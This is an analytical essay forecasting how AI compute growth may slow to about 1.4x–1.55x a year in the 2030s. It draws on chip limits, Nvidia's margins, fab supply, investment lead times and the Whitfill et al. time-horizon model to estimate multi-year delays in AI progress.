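The researchers extended both trends until they reached a limit. They assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and would probably stop somewhere between that size and 3 nanometres. After that, designers could add cores only by making each one simpler. In past GPUs, the simplest cores had about 600,000 transistors each, and the researchers assumed that future designs could not go far below that.

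The calculation was repeated 1,000 times with different limits. In the median result, transistors stopped shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing around 2033. The fastest GPUs levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, counting only 32-bit operations outside the matrix units.

Chips released since then have reached the lower end of that range. AMD rates its 2023 MI300X at about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Nvidia rates a 2025 gaming GPU, the RTX 5090, at about 1.0 × 10¹⁴. If the upper end is right, the best GPUs could still become about six times as fast as the MI300X.

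However, this measure has become less relevant to AI. The H100 performs about 67 trillion such operations a second with one die, and the B200 about 80 trillion with two. By this measure, speed per die fell 40%, while 16-bit speed in the matrix units rose, because Nvidia used the area for the arithmetic that AI needs. The forecast ceiling therefore does not directly limit AI computation.

The predicted dates are also doubtful, because they rely on the names of manufacturing processes. "3 nanometres" no longer describes the size of any part of a transistor. If it did, moving from 3 to 2 nanometres would fit 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area, but TSMC expects about 1.15 times as many. The names could reach "0.7 nanometres" in the 2030s while real transistors still had room to shrink. The researchers also assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous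 15 years, and they left out chips with several layers of circuits.

They also cite other estimates, including one from 2021 by the online writer Veedrac, who thought density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well manufacturers could stack circuits. At 1.15x a year, a 20-fold improvement would take 21 years. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop progress completely in the 2030s. A gradual slowdown is more likely, and TSMC's plans suggest it has already begun.

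### What happens if Nvidia's profits fall?

A B200 that sells for about $37,000 costs Nvidia around $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory costs $2,900 and packaging $1,100, while the processor dies account for less than 15% of the production cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is therefore more than 80%. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 slightly higher, above 85%.

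Competition could lower these prices, giving buyers more compute per dollar even if the chips don't improve. The commenter who estimated growth in speed per area expected a fourfold gain from this by 2045. That is possible for chips alone. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's price study, and the parts for most of those chips cost roughly $53 billion, according to Epoch AI. Selling the chips at the cost of their parts would give buyers about 3.7 times as much compute per dollar.

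A data centre also needs servers, networks, cooling and buildings, which do not become cheaper when Nvidia earns less, so Nesov estimated that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of a training system's cost. Removing all of them would cut that cost by a factor of 2.5.

The result is similar for the B200. Nesov's figure of $4 million for a rack of 72 packages comes to about $55,600 per package. If Nvidia sold each one at cost, buyers would save $30,600, which would cut the system's price by a factor of 2.2. A fourfold gain would require the total to fall to $13,900, less than the $18,600 that buyers already spend on everything other than the chip. Nvidia also has to pay for research and needs some profit, so a gain of less than twofold is more realistic. The profits of suppliers such as memory makers could shrink too, but they are a much smaller part of the total.

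The disagreement makes only a small difference to annual growth over a long period. The commenter expected price-performance to grow about 1.4x a year through 2045 because of lower margins, faster chips, and manufacturing costs that fall 5% a year. If lower margins yield a 2.2x gain instead of a fourfold one, the rate drops to about 1.37x. If faster chips also contribute 1.2x a year instead of 1.25x, it drops to 1.31x.

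The gain may also come before the 2030s. Some companies already avoid most of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's price data, Google's TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's B200. That comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would gain less. As more companies use such chips or negotiate lower prices with Nvidia, compute will grow faster for a few years and have less room to grow afterwards.

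### Does better hardware require ever more research?

Another commenter asked Nesov why he expected chips to keep improving if spending on them stopped growing. Chip companies pay for research out of their revenue. If each improvement requires more research than the last, a limit on spending would slow both the growth in the number of chips and the improvement of each chip.

Economists have found strong evidence that improvements do get harder. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the growth of transistor density with the amount of research behind it. They used a simple relationship:

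growth rate of density = research effort × research productivity

Transistor density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014. But keeping up that pace in 2014 took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, measured as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity therefore fell about 7% a year. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before.

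These figures suggest that with flat research spending, improvements would slow much more gradually than the commenter thought, rather than drop to nearly zero, because companies would keep their researchers, who would still make progress. If density now doubles every 3.1 years, the next doublings would take about 3.5, 4.0 and 4.6 years, and growth would slow from 1.25x to 1.16x a year over roughly a decade. Halving research effort would slow growth faster, to about 1.12x a year as soon as the smaller budgets affected new processes.

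This calculation may be too optimistic because it assumes that improvements become harder at the same pace as before 2014. Density growth has slowed since then even though the chip industry has earned and spent much more. Recent doublings have probably needed more than 14% extra research.

Nesov replied that the benefits of this decade's spending have not arrived yet. New chip technologies take many years to develop. EUV lithography, for example, took more than two decades to go from early research to mass production. Money that chipmakers earned from the AI boom after 2022 could not have much improved the processes they are introducing in 2026, but it could improve those of the 2030s. Nesov was cautious about this argument because he saw no clear sign that higher spending had been a major cause of recent progress.

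Phone makers also help fund research, because they buy chips made with the same leading-edge processes as AI chips. The commenter who raised the problem accepted that these purchases might pay for enough research to keep transistors improving. They might pay for less if expensive memory reduces phone sales, as Dylan Patel expects. Work on AI chip designs depends more directly on AI revenue.

A plateau in AI spending would therefore probably slow chip progress over many years without stopping it. The median guess in one comment under Nesov's post was that speed per area would grow 1.2x a year after the one-time gains end. The later estimate of 1.25x is higher than TSMC's plans support. If density grows 1.07x to 1.15x a year and designers continue to add 1.1x, speed per area grows 1.18x to 1.27x. Without another large design improvement like the H100's, the rate would be closer to 1.1x. About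 1.2x is a reasonable central estimate for the early 2030s, and the rate would likely fall later if research budgets stop growing.

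## How fast compute grows when only factories and better chips remain

Once the one-time sources of growth run out, compute will probably grow 1.4x to 1.55x a year in the 2030s, compared with 3.5x to 5x in the early 2020s. Vladimir Nesov estimated a rate like this in 2025 from AI companies' budgets, and a commenter on his post did the same from the output of chip factories.

### Nesov's projection

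*Slowdown After 2028* follows the largest training systems, from the one OpenAI used for GPT-4 to one a company might build in 2028.

| Year | Chips | Cost | Rated speed (FLOP per second) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | No estimate | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
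| 2028 | A later generation | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Rated speed rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55x a year. Part of this comes from better price-performance. The 2024 system cost about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the 2026 system about $22,000, so price-performance improved 1.42x a year, close to the 1.39x Epoch AI had measured over a longer period. The rest comes from bigger budgets, with the cost of a system growing 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026.

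Two more years on this trend lead to the $140 billion system of 2028, which is about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's. Nesov then holds spending constant, because he doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion for the 2030 system unless AI had become much more capable. After 2028, the largest system gets faster only as price-performance improves, by 1.4x a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold rise takes about 22 years, until 2050, compared with six years for the first.

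Nesov based his spending limit on the revenue of today's technology giants. A product that is mildly useful to almost everyone earns about $100 billion a year, and he thought the winning AI companies might stay near that level if models did not get much better. A company with that revenue could afford a new 5-gigawatt system every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. This limit may be too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $72 billion by mid-2026. But a higher limit would only postpone the slowdown. If a company built the $770 billion system in 2030, fast growth would last two years longer before slowing to the same 1.4x.

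Two one-time gains could shorten the wait. Buildings and power supplies outlast chips, so a company could later spend the $60 billion on chips as well, which would buy 1.4 times as much compute. Nesov also expects training runs to get longer than 3.5 months once methods change more slowly. Extending them to 8.6 months, which Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run, would multiply the compute per run by another 2.5. Together these gains equal nearly four years of growth at 1.4x a year.

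Nesov has since lowered his figures for the late 2020s. His *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest model of 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 2031. On these figures, compute grows 3.9x a year until 2028 and 2.2x a year from 2028 to 2031. The slowdown still starts in 2028 but is much gentler at first than a drop to 1.4x.

### The estimate from chip supply

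In the commenter's formula, the share of the world's chips used in one training run stops growing once the one-time gains are gone. Compute then grows only through chip production, which by then depends on new fabs, and computing speed per area. The commenter's median guesses were 1.3x a year for production and 1.2x a year for speed per area, which multiply to 1.56x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.8 times slower than Nesov's 3.55x a year, while Nesov's 1.4x is 3.7 times slower than his 3.55x.

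The commenter was unsure about both guesses and thought 1.2x for each was also very plausible. That would give 1.44x, close to Nesov's figure.

Nesov did not see why world chip supply should determine what one company builds. He called a company's share of the chip market "a ratio of two unrelated numbers" unless it becomes extremely large or small. That share may be large enough to matter by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation worldwide, by Epoch AI's reference estimate, so their joint share could grow at most 2.6 times. If their compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 3x, they would be using all of the world's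 compute in a little over three years.

### How the two estimates converged

The commenter suggested that Nesov's assumption of constant spending was too pessimistic, since budgets should at least grow with the economy. Nesov then looked for a precedent in the dot-com boom. Around 2000, telecoms companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3 had the largest investment projects, which cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much.

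He assumed a similar threefold rise for AI. The richest AI companies of 2050 could then invest $420 billion a year, and a training system that used two years of investment would cost $840 billion. That is six times the cost of the 2028 system, so spending would grow nearly 1.1x a year. Combined with a 1.4x yearly improvement in price-performance, compute would grow about 1.55x a year, the same as the commenter's estimate. The second 2,000-fold rise would then be complete by about 2045 instead of 2050. He and the commenter both considered this rate roughly plausible for 2028 to 2045.

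Newer figures support growth of about 1.1x a year in the largest budgets. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is 8 to 12 times as much as the largest dot-com projects, or growth of 9 to 10% a year since then. But this compares spending at the height of one boom with spending in a later boom, and budgets could be much smaller after the current one.

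Nesov and the commenter agree on 1.55x but disagree about prices. If spending grows 1.1x a year and chip production 1.3x, each dollar must buy 1.18x as much chip area every year, or 17 times as much after 17 years. The lower margins and cheaper manufacturing that the commenter expected would account for about a ninefold increase. Nesov thought that lower margins would contribute at most a factor of 2.5 and that wafers would probably not get cheaper, because they are becoming harder to make.

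On Nesov's view of prices, compute would grow only about 1.4x a year if spending grew 1.1x and speed per area 1.2x. Reaching 1.55x would require spending to grow 1.23x a year, which would turn a $140 billion system into one costing nearly $5 trillion by 2045. Cheaper networks, power equipment and buildings could close part of the gap, and Nesov thinks they may keep improving even if chips stall. He also considers the 1.4x trend in price-performance more reliable than any forecast that far ahead built from separate causes. The commenter conceded that 1.3x for production might be too high after 2035.

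### From the slowest case to the fastest

The table shows how long another 2,000-fold rise takes at different rates. The last column counts from 2028.

| Case | Sources of growth | Growth a year | Rise in ten years | Time for a 2,000-fold rise | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2022–2028 | Mostly higher spending | 3.55x | 320,000x | 6 years | 2034 |
| Optimistic | Production 1.65x, efficiency 1.35x | 2.2x | 3,000x | 9.5 years | 2037 |
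| Agreed estimate | Production 1.3x, efficiency 1.2x (or spending 1.1x, price-performance 1.4x) | 1.55x | 80x | 17 years | 2045 |
| Constant spending | Price-performance 1.4x | 1.4x | 29x | 23 years | About 2050 |
| Pessimistic | Production 1.14x, efficiency 1.1x | 1.25x | 10x | 34 years | 2062 |

The pessimistic case assumes that leading-edge capacity keeps growing at the 14% a year that SEMI projected, that AI's share of it stays constant, and that chips improve only slowly. The small density gains of TSMC's next processes and a delay in an industry roadmap make the last assumption credible. The roadmap once predicted that the half-pitch of a chip's finest lines (half the distance from one line to the next) would reach 8 nanometres in 2028. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that a newer edition puts this in 2033. The delay may overstate the problem because, according to the roadmap,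 better circuit layouts and advanced packaging have made finer lines less urgent.

The optimistic case takes its factors from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress. The forecast combines 1.65x for production with 1.35x for chip efficiency, and predicts that the world's AI compute will grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. It has held up so far, since companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025 and sales are still growing fast. But it covers years in which AI chips could take wafers from phones and laptops.

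If wafer production grew 1.65x a year for nine and a half years in the 2030s, it would end up more than 100 times higher than at the start. A shorter burst of fab construction is more plausible, but even a historic one would save only about two years. If production grew 1.65x a year for four years and 1.3x a year afterwards, with efficiency growing 1.2x a year throughout, the 2,000-fold rise would take about 15 years instead of 17.

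The agreed estimate is demanding too. If production grows 1.3x a year for 17 years, the yearly output of AI chips, measured by area, rises almost 90-fold. If chipmakers own about 750 EUV machines at the end of 2030 and expand that stock by 30% a year, they would need about 640 new ones in 2035. That is nearly six times as many as ASML may make in 2028, although faster machines would reduce the number needed.

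The evidence on fabs points to wafer growth of 14 to 22% a year in the late 2020s. If efficiency also improves 1.2x a year, compute would grow 1.37x to 1.46x a year. About 1.4x to 1.45x therefore seems the best-supported rate for the 2030s, and 1.55x would require chipmakers to expand faster than their present plans imply. Over ten years, compute would grow 29-fold at 1.4x a year and 80-fold at 1.55x.

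### Comparison with earlier growth

Before about 2010, training compute grew roughly in step with Moore's law, at 1.4x to 1.5x a year. Researchers had small budgets, so they mostly trained larger models when computers became cheaper. Growth is expected to return to about that pace in the 2030s. Chips now improve more slowly, though, so about half of the growth would have to come from new factories.

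Keeping up 1.3x growth in chip production for 17 years would be unusual in an industry that is already large and whose factories get more expensive with each generation. Solar power and mobile phones grew much faster in their fastest periods, but a new product can grow quickly from almost nothing without using much of the world's capital or skilled labour.

### Epoch AI's model of longer lead times

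Compute growth could slow well before AI companies use up the world's chips. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer and that investors want to see results from one project before paying for the next. They estimated lead times for different levels of investment in one developer's compute.

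| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do or wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Wait for major upgrades to an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Wait for a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

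The lead time grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. (The article also mentions eight months, and considers four possible.)

Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but they would lose an enormous amount if they overestimated the returns. Edelman and Ho therefore expect them to increase it about tenfold, wait until the new models are earning money, and then decide on the next step. Longer projects delay the results and therefore the next investment.

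Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. Its spending had grown about 2.2x in a year, from $6 billion to $13 billion. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added lead times delay this to around 2035. In that case, the value of its compute grows only 1.5x a year on average over the decade. This figure measures dollars, unlike the 1.55x above. Since each dollar buys 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing speed every year, the compute itself would grow about 2x a year.

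The model also describes a developer's whole stock of compute, which it uses for research, training and serving users. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep increasing the compute of their largest training runs 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of this stock for training.

So far, spending has grown much faster than the model implies. OpenAI's spending was growing 3x a year by November 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from 2.2x when Edelman and Ho wrote. If the value of OpenAI's compute has risen in step with its spending, that value now needs to grow only 1.4x a year to reach a trillion dollars by 2035. Unless growth slows sharply soon, 2035 looks too late.

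One reason is that investors could learn whether AI would earn money without waiting for each new data centre. Revenue from existing models rose within months, and lenders accepted leases and guarantees as security. Developers also used compute that already existed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. xAI had built the first 100,000-chip stage of Colossus in 122 days, much less than the one to two years in the table.

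Taking over a competitor's data centre avoids long lead times, but it adds nothing to the world's supply of computing power, so it works only while there is capacity left to rent. Growth in the computing power sold worldwide may have slowed a little since 2024, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025.

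The part of the model about new fabs remains largely untested because OpenAI's spending was well below $300 billion. Construction times do seem to be starting to matter. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to other companies delivering capacity late. Chip and memory shortages reflect the same problem. Long lead times seem more likely to slow AI companies through shortages like these than through investors who insist on waiting.

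### A smooth slowdown or a crash

Nesov expects compute to grow unevenly rather than at a steady annual rate such as 1.55x. He foresees "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", followed by faster growth from a lower level. Many AI and cloud companies would go bankrupt or become irrelevant, with Google a possible exception. The industry would then take years to match its largest projects of the late 2020s, as the telecoms industry did after the dot-com boom.

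The table compares the two paths in a simple example. Spending is 100 in 2030 on both. It then grows 1.1x a year on the smooth path, while on the crash path it falls by 60% over two years and then grows 1.2x a year. On both paths, purchases of compute grew 2.5x a year until 2030, price-performance improves 1.4x a year, and all chips keep working. The stock of compute is measured in units where the compute bought in 2030 equals 100.

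| Year | Spending, smooth path | Stock at year-end, smooth path | Spending, crash path | Stock at year-end, crash path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 167 | 100 | 167 |
| 2031 | 110 | 321 | 60 | 251 |
| 2032 | 121 | 558 | 40 | 329 |
| 2033 | 133 | 923 | 48 | 461 |
| 2034 | 146 | 1,486 | 58 | 682 |
| 2035 | 161 | 2,352 | 69 | 1,054 |

The stock of compute keeps growing even during the crash, by 1.5x in 2031 and 1.3x in 2032, because companies add new chips to those they already own and each dollar buys more compute. By 2035 the crash path has less than half the compute of the smooth path, which puts it a little under two years behind. Spending doesn't catch up with the smooth path until around 2045. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* similarly estimates that the end of a bubble would leave the largest models of 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would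 otherwise have.

On the smooth path, the world's total stock of compute grows 1.9x in 2031 and almost 1.6x in 2035, although purchases grow only 1.54x a year. A rate of 1.55x therefore understates the stock's growth in the first years after a slowdown. A single training system benefits less from this faster growth if its developer builds it from one generation of chips, as Nesov assumes.

A real crash could do more damage than the example because it would also stop chipmakers from building fabs. If they resumed construction only after demand recovered, new capacity would arrive three to five years later, and shortages would slow the recovery. But surviving companies could buy bankrupt companies' data centres cheaply, so the largest training runs might keep growing while the industry shrank.

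Investors were already worried about a downturn in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI investors to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more. In their latest quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

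Credit markets also showed some strain. The investment bank Jefferies noted that the extra interest investors demanded on corporate bonds and the cost of insuring against default had both risen, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Christopher Wood of Jefferies thought the investment race might peak in 2026 or at least pause.

Spending plans and customers' budgets suggested the opposite. In the same Jefferies note, the average forecast for investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2027 was $1.04 trillion, compared with more than $720 billion in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes the 2026 figure as nearly three times the level of two years earlier. None of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget.

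These figures are weak evidence about whether a crash would come in 2027, in the early 2030s or at all. An early crash would lower the starting point for the 2030s. If spending levelled off at $70 billion per training system instead of $140 billion, every later milestone would be delayed by about two years at growth of 1.4x a year, or about a year and a half at 1.55x.

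## How slower compute growth slows AI progress

In the 2030s compute will probably grow 1.4x to 1.55x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter to a third as fast as growth of 4x a year. This would slow AI progress because training runs would grow more slowly and researchers would get less extra compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### Training runs and experiments

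A larger training run usually gives a better model even if the developer changes nothing else. Experiments help less directly, by leading researchers to better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that reaches the same capability with less training compute.

Finding such software takes a lot of compute, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that experiments at close to the scale of the largest models have been important to past progress.

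Training runs and experiments compete for the same chips. Greenblatt thinks developers have trained smaller models than they could have, so that they can train more of them and learn from each one. GPT-4 cost users about $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), and Anthropic's much newer Mythos costs only about $50. When compute becomes scarce, developers may therefore accept smaller models so that they can keep running experiments.

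Greenblatt also estimated that a model trained in 2026 with only as much compute as GPT-3 would match the best models from about three years earlier. GPT-3 was six and a half to seven years old in 2026, so by that estimate, better algorithms and data account for a little over half of the progress since GPT-3, and more compute accounts for the rest.

But this does not show how fast algorithms would have improved with less compute for research. In a discussion under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter argued that algorithmic progress stops when compute stops growing, because researchers have plenty of ideas but need large experiments to find out which ones work. Another agreed that research uses a lot of compute but expected algorithmic progress to slow only a little.

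### A formula for the slowdown

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, called the AI's 50% time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model of how this trend depends on compute. It uses these symbols:

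- Y is the 50% time horizon.
- C is the compute used for training.
- E is the compute used for experiments.
- A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra experiments speed up research.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

They start by assuming that time horizon depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function F:

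Y = F(A × C)

They then use a standard economic model of research to describe how algorithms improve. In this "ideas equation", dA/dt is the rate at which A increases over time, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this growth rate, while past improvements lower it because the easiest ideas have gone. If E stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly. For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows λ times as fast as E and the bottom β times as fast as A, so:

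growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

All these growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year.

The next step is to link effective compute to time horizon. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows at the combined rate of C and A, so:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

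If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Calling that rate g gives the final result:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and his co-authors infer that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

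This example uses their estimate of 0.454 for γ and the estimate of 0.95 they use for λ/β at OpenAI. The table compares compute growth of 4x a year with growth at half that rate and with growth of 1.45x a year, which is plausible for the 2030s.

| | Fast growth | Half as fast | 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth a year | 4x | 2x | 1.45x |
| Algorithmic gain a year | 3.7x | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| Effective compute growth a year | 15x | 3.9x | 2.1x |
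| Time horizon growth a year | 3.4x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| Doubling time of time horizon | 7 months | 14 months | 25 months |

Compute growth of 4x a year reproduces METR's seven-month doubling time. If training compute grew only 2x a year but algorithms kept improving 3.7x a year, the doubling time would be nine months. It would also be nine months if training compute kept growing 4x a year and only algorithmic progress slowed.

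### A test on two families of models

The formula holds only if, with the same algorithms, multiplying training compute by a given number always multiplies time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated time horizons from benchmark scores.

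They then fitted a line for each combination of model family and benchmark, using 30 data points in total. The lines could start at different heights but had to share one slope, which explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in time horizon (R² = 0.906).

The largest models did slightly worse than the lines predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, so some had a better balance between model size and training text than others. The researchers therefore replaced each model's training compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally accurate model. This raised the R² to 0.949.

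The test covers a wide range of compute, about four orders of magnitude, but the researchers do not consider it decisive because it includes only two model families. It keeps algorithms fixed, so it supports the link between training compute and time horizon but does not test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. That half of the argument relies on the ideas equation.

Even after the adjustment, the gains from extra compute seemed to shrink slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress more. In the researchers' alternative forecast, which allows for shrinking gains, the ability to do tasks that take a person a week arrives seven years later than on the trend, compared with two years later in the main forecast.

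### A delay of four to seven years

To apply the formula, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that each dollar would keep buying more compute at the past rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028, then more slowly. After 2030, it keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

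On the old trend, AI would reach 50% reliability in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. Slower compute growth would delay this to 2033 and delay 80% reliability by seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because the tasks models can complete that reliably are shorter, so more doublings in task length remain when compute slows. If the slowdown lengthens the doubling time from 7 to 21 months, each remaining doubling takes 14 months longer. A milestone three doublings away then arrives 3.5 years late, and one six doublings away arrives seven years late.

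OpenAI has kept expanding quickly since that forecast. It plans to triple its compute spending in 2026 and to run several times as many gigawatts of data centres in 2027 as at the end of 2025. These plans make a slowdown before 2028 less likely, but they do not cover 2028 to 2030, when the forecast slowdown begins. If the doubling time is 7 months before the slowdown and 21 months after it, each extra year of fast growth would bring later milestones forward by two years.

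### Do researchers matter as much as chips?

In the ideas equation, compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding human researchers or AI systems that do research makes no difference. Whitfill and his co-authors chose this assumption partly because it is simple, and they acknowledge that it rules out self-sustaining software progress from the start.

An appendix also includes human researchers in the analysis, using an estimate that labour has about twice as much weight as compute in OpenAI's research. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. If staff growth continued at that rate and compute growth halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

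The correction is small because OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than its staff. With compute growing 4x a year, chips would account for about 60% of the growth in research input despite their lower weight. A similar calculation with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives about 70%.

Growth in research staff matters more when compute growth slows more. If compute growth fell from 4x to 1.45x a year and staff kept growing 1.6x a year, time horizon growth would fall by 63%, compared with 73% under the original formula. But a company would find it hard to increase its staff that quickly for a decade, especially if investors were no longer willing to pay for much more compute.

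A stronger objection, which Seth Herd made in a comment on Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, is that companies will put more effort into algorithms when compute becomes a less promising way to improve AI. They may also spend money on research that they cannot spend on chips. Algorithmic progress might then hold steady or speed up. This would reduce the slowdown, but companies already have a strong reason to look for better algorithms and compete for the best researchers. Extra money would probably raise salaries as well as produce more research.

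### The faster trend since 2024

METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. If time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to grow 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so growth of 4x a year would have to become about 11x.

Compute growth did not speed up nearly that much. OpenAI's total compute kept growing a little over 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and growth in world sales of AI chips slowed. The formula therefore does not explain the largest recent change in the trend it describes.

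Benchmarks that METR did not design also show fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It rated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That rate corresponds to time horizons doubling every four to five months.

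Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the acceleration. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in its o3 model as in the earlier o1. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that companies could raise the amount about another 30-fold with the chips they already had. Compute for reinforcement learning could therefore grow much faster than total compute, but only by taking a rising share of each company's compute. Once reinforcement learning takes most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget.

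If the faster trend has a lasting cause, however, AI progress in the 2030s would be faster. Under the formula, slowing compute growth from 4x to 1.45x a year multiplies the doubling time by 3.7, so a seven-month doubling time becomes about 26 months and a four-month doubling time becomes about 15.

### The case for extending the straight line

Some forecasters think the date predicts AI progress better than compute does. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both of METR's trends as straight lines on a logarithmic scale. AI would then complete software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) by the end of 2027 on the recent trend, or by the end of 2029 on the longer one. The author expects the recent trend to be more accurate, but warns that METR's tasks are more clearly defined and easier to score than most real work.

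Supporters of the straight line often point to Moore's law. Chip companies changed their spending many times, yet the number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades. In a rough comparison up to 2010, the calendar year predicted progress slightly better than cumulative investment did, and cumulative investment predicted it better than yearly revenue and investment did. One possible reason is that some research steps must happen in sequence, and more money can't speed them up much. Another is that the forces that speed up progress and those that slow it down often roughly cancel out.

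But the chip industry never had a slowdown in research growth like the slowdown in compute growth that AI companies may face. Its research effort on transistor density rose steadily, by only about 7% a year, from the early 1970s to 2014. When an input grows this steadily, the data cannot show whether progress depends on the input or simply on time. Whitfill and colleagues have the same problem because they rely on two quantities that both grew steadily over the same years. The two approaches give different answers only after compute growth changes.

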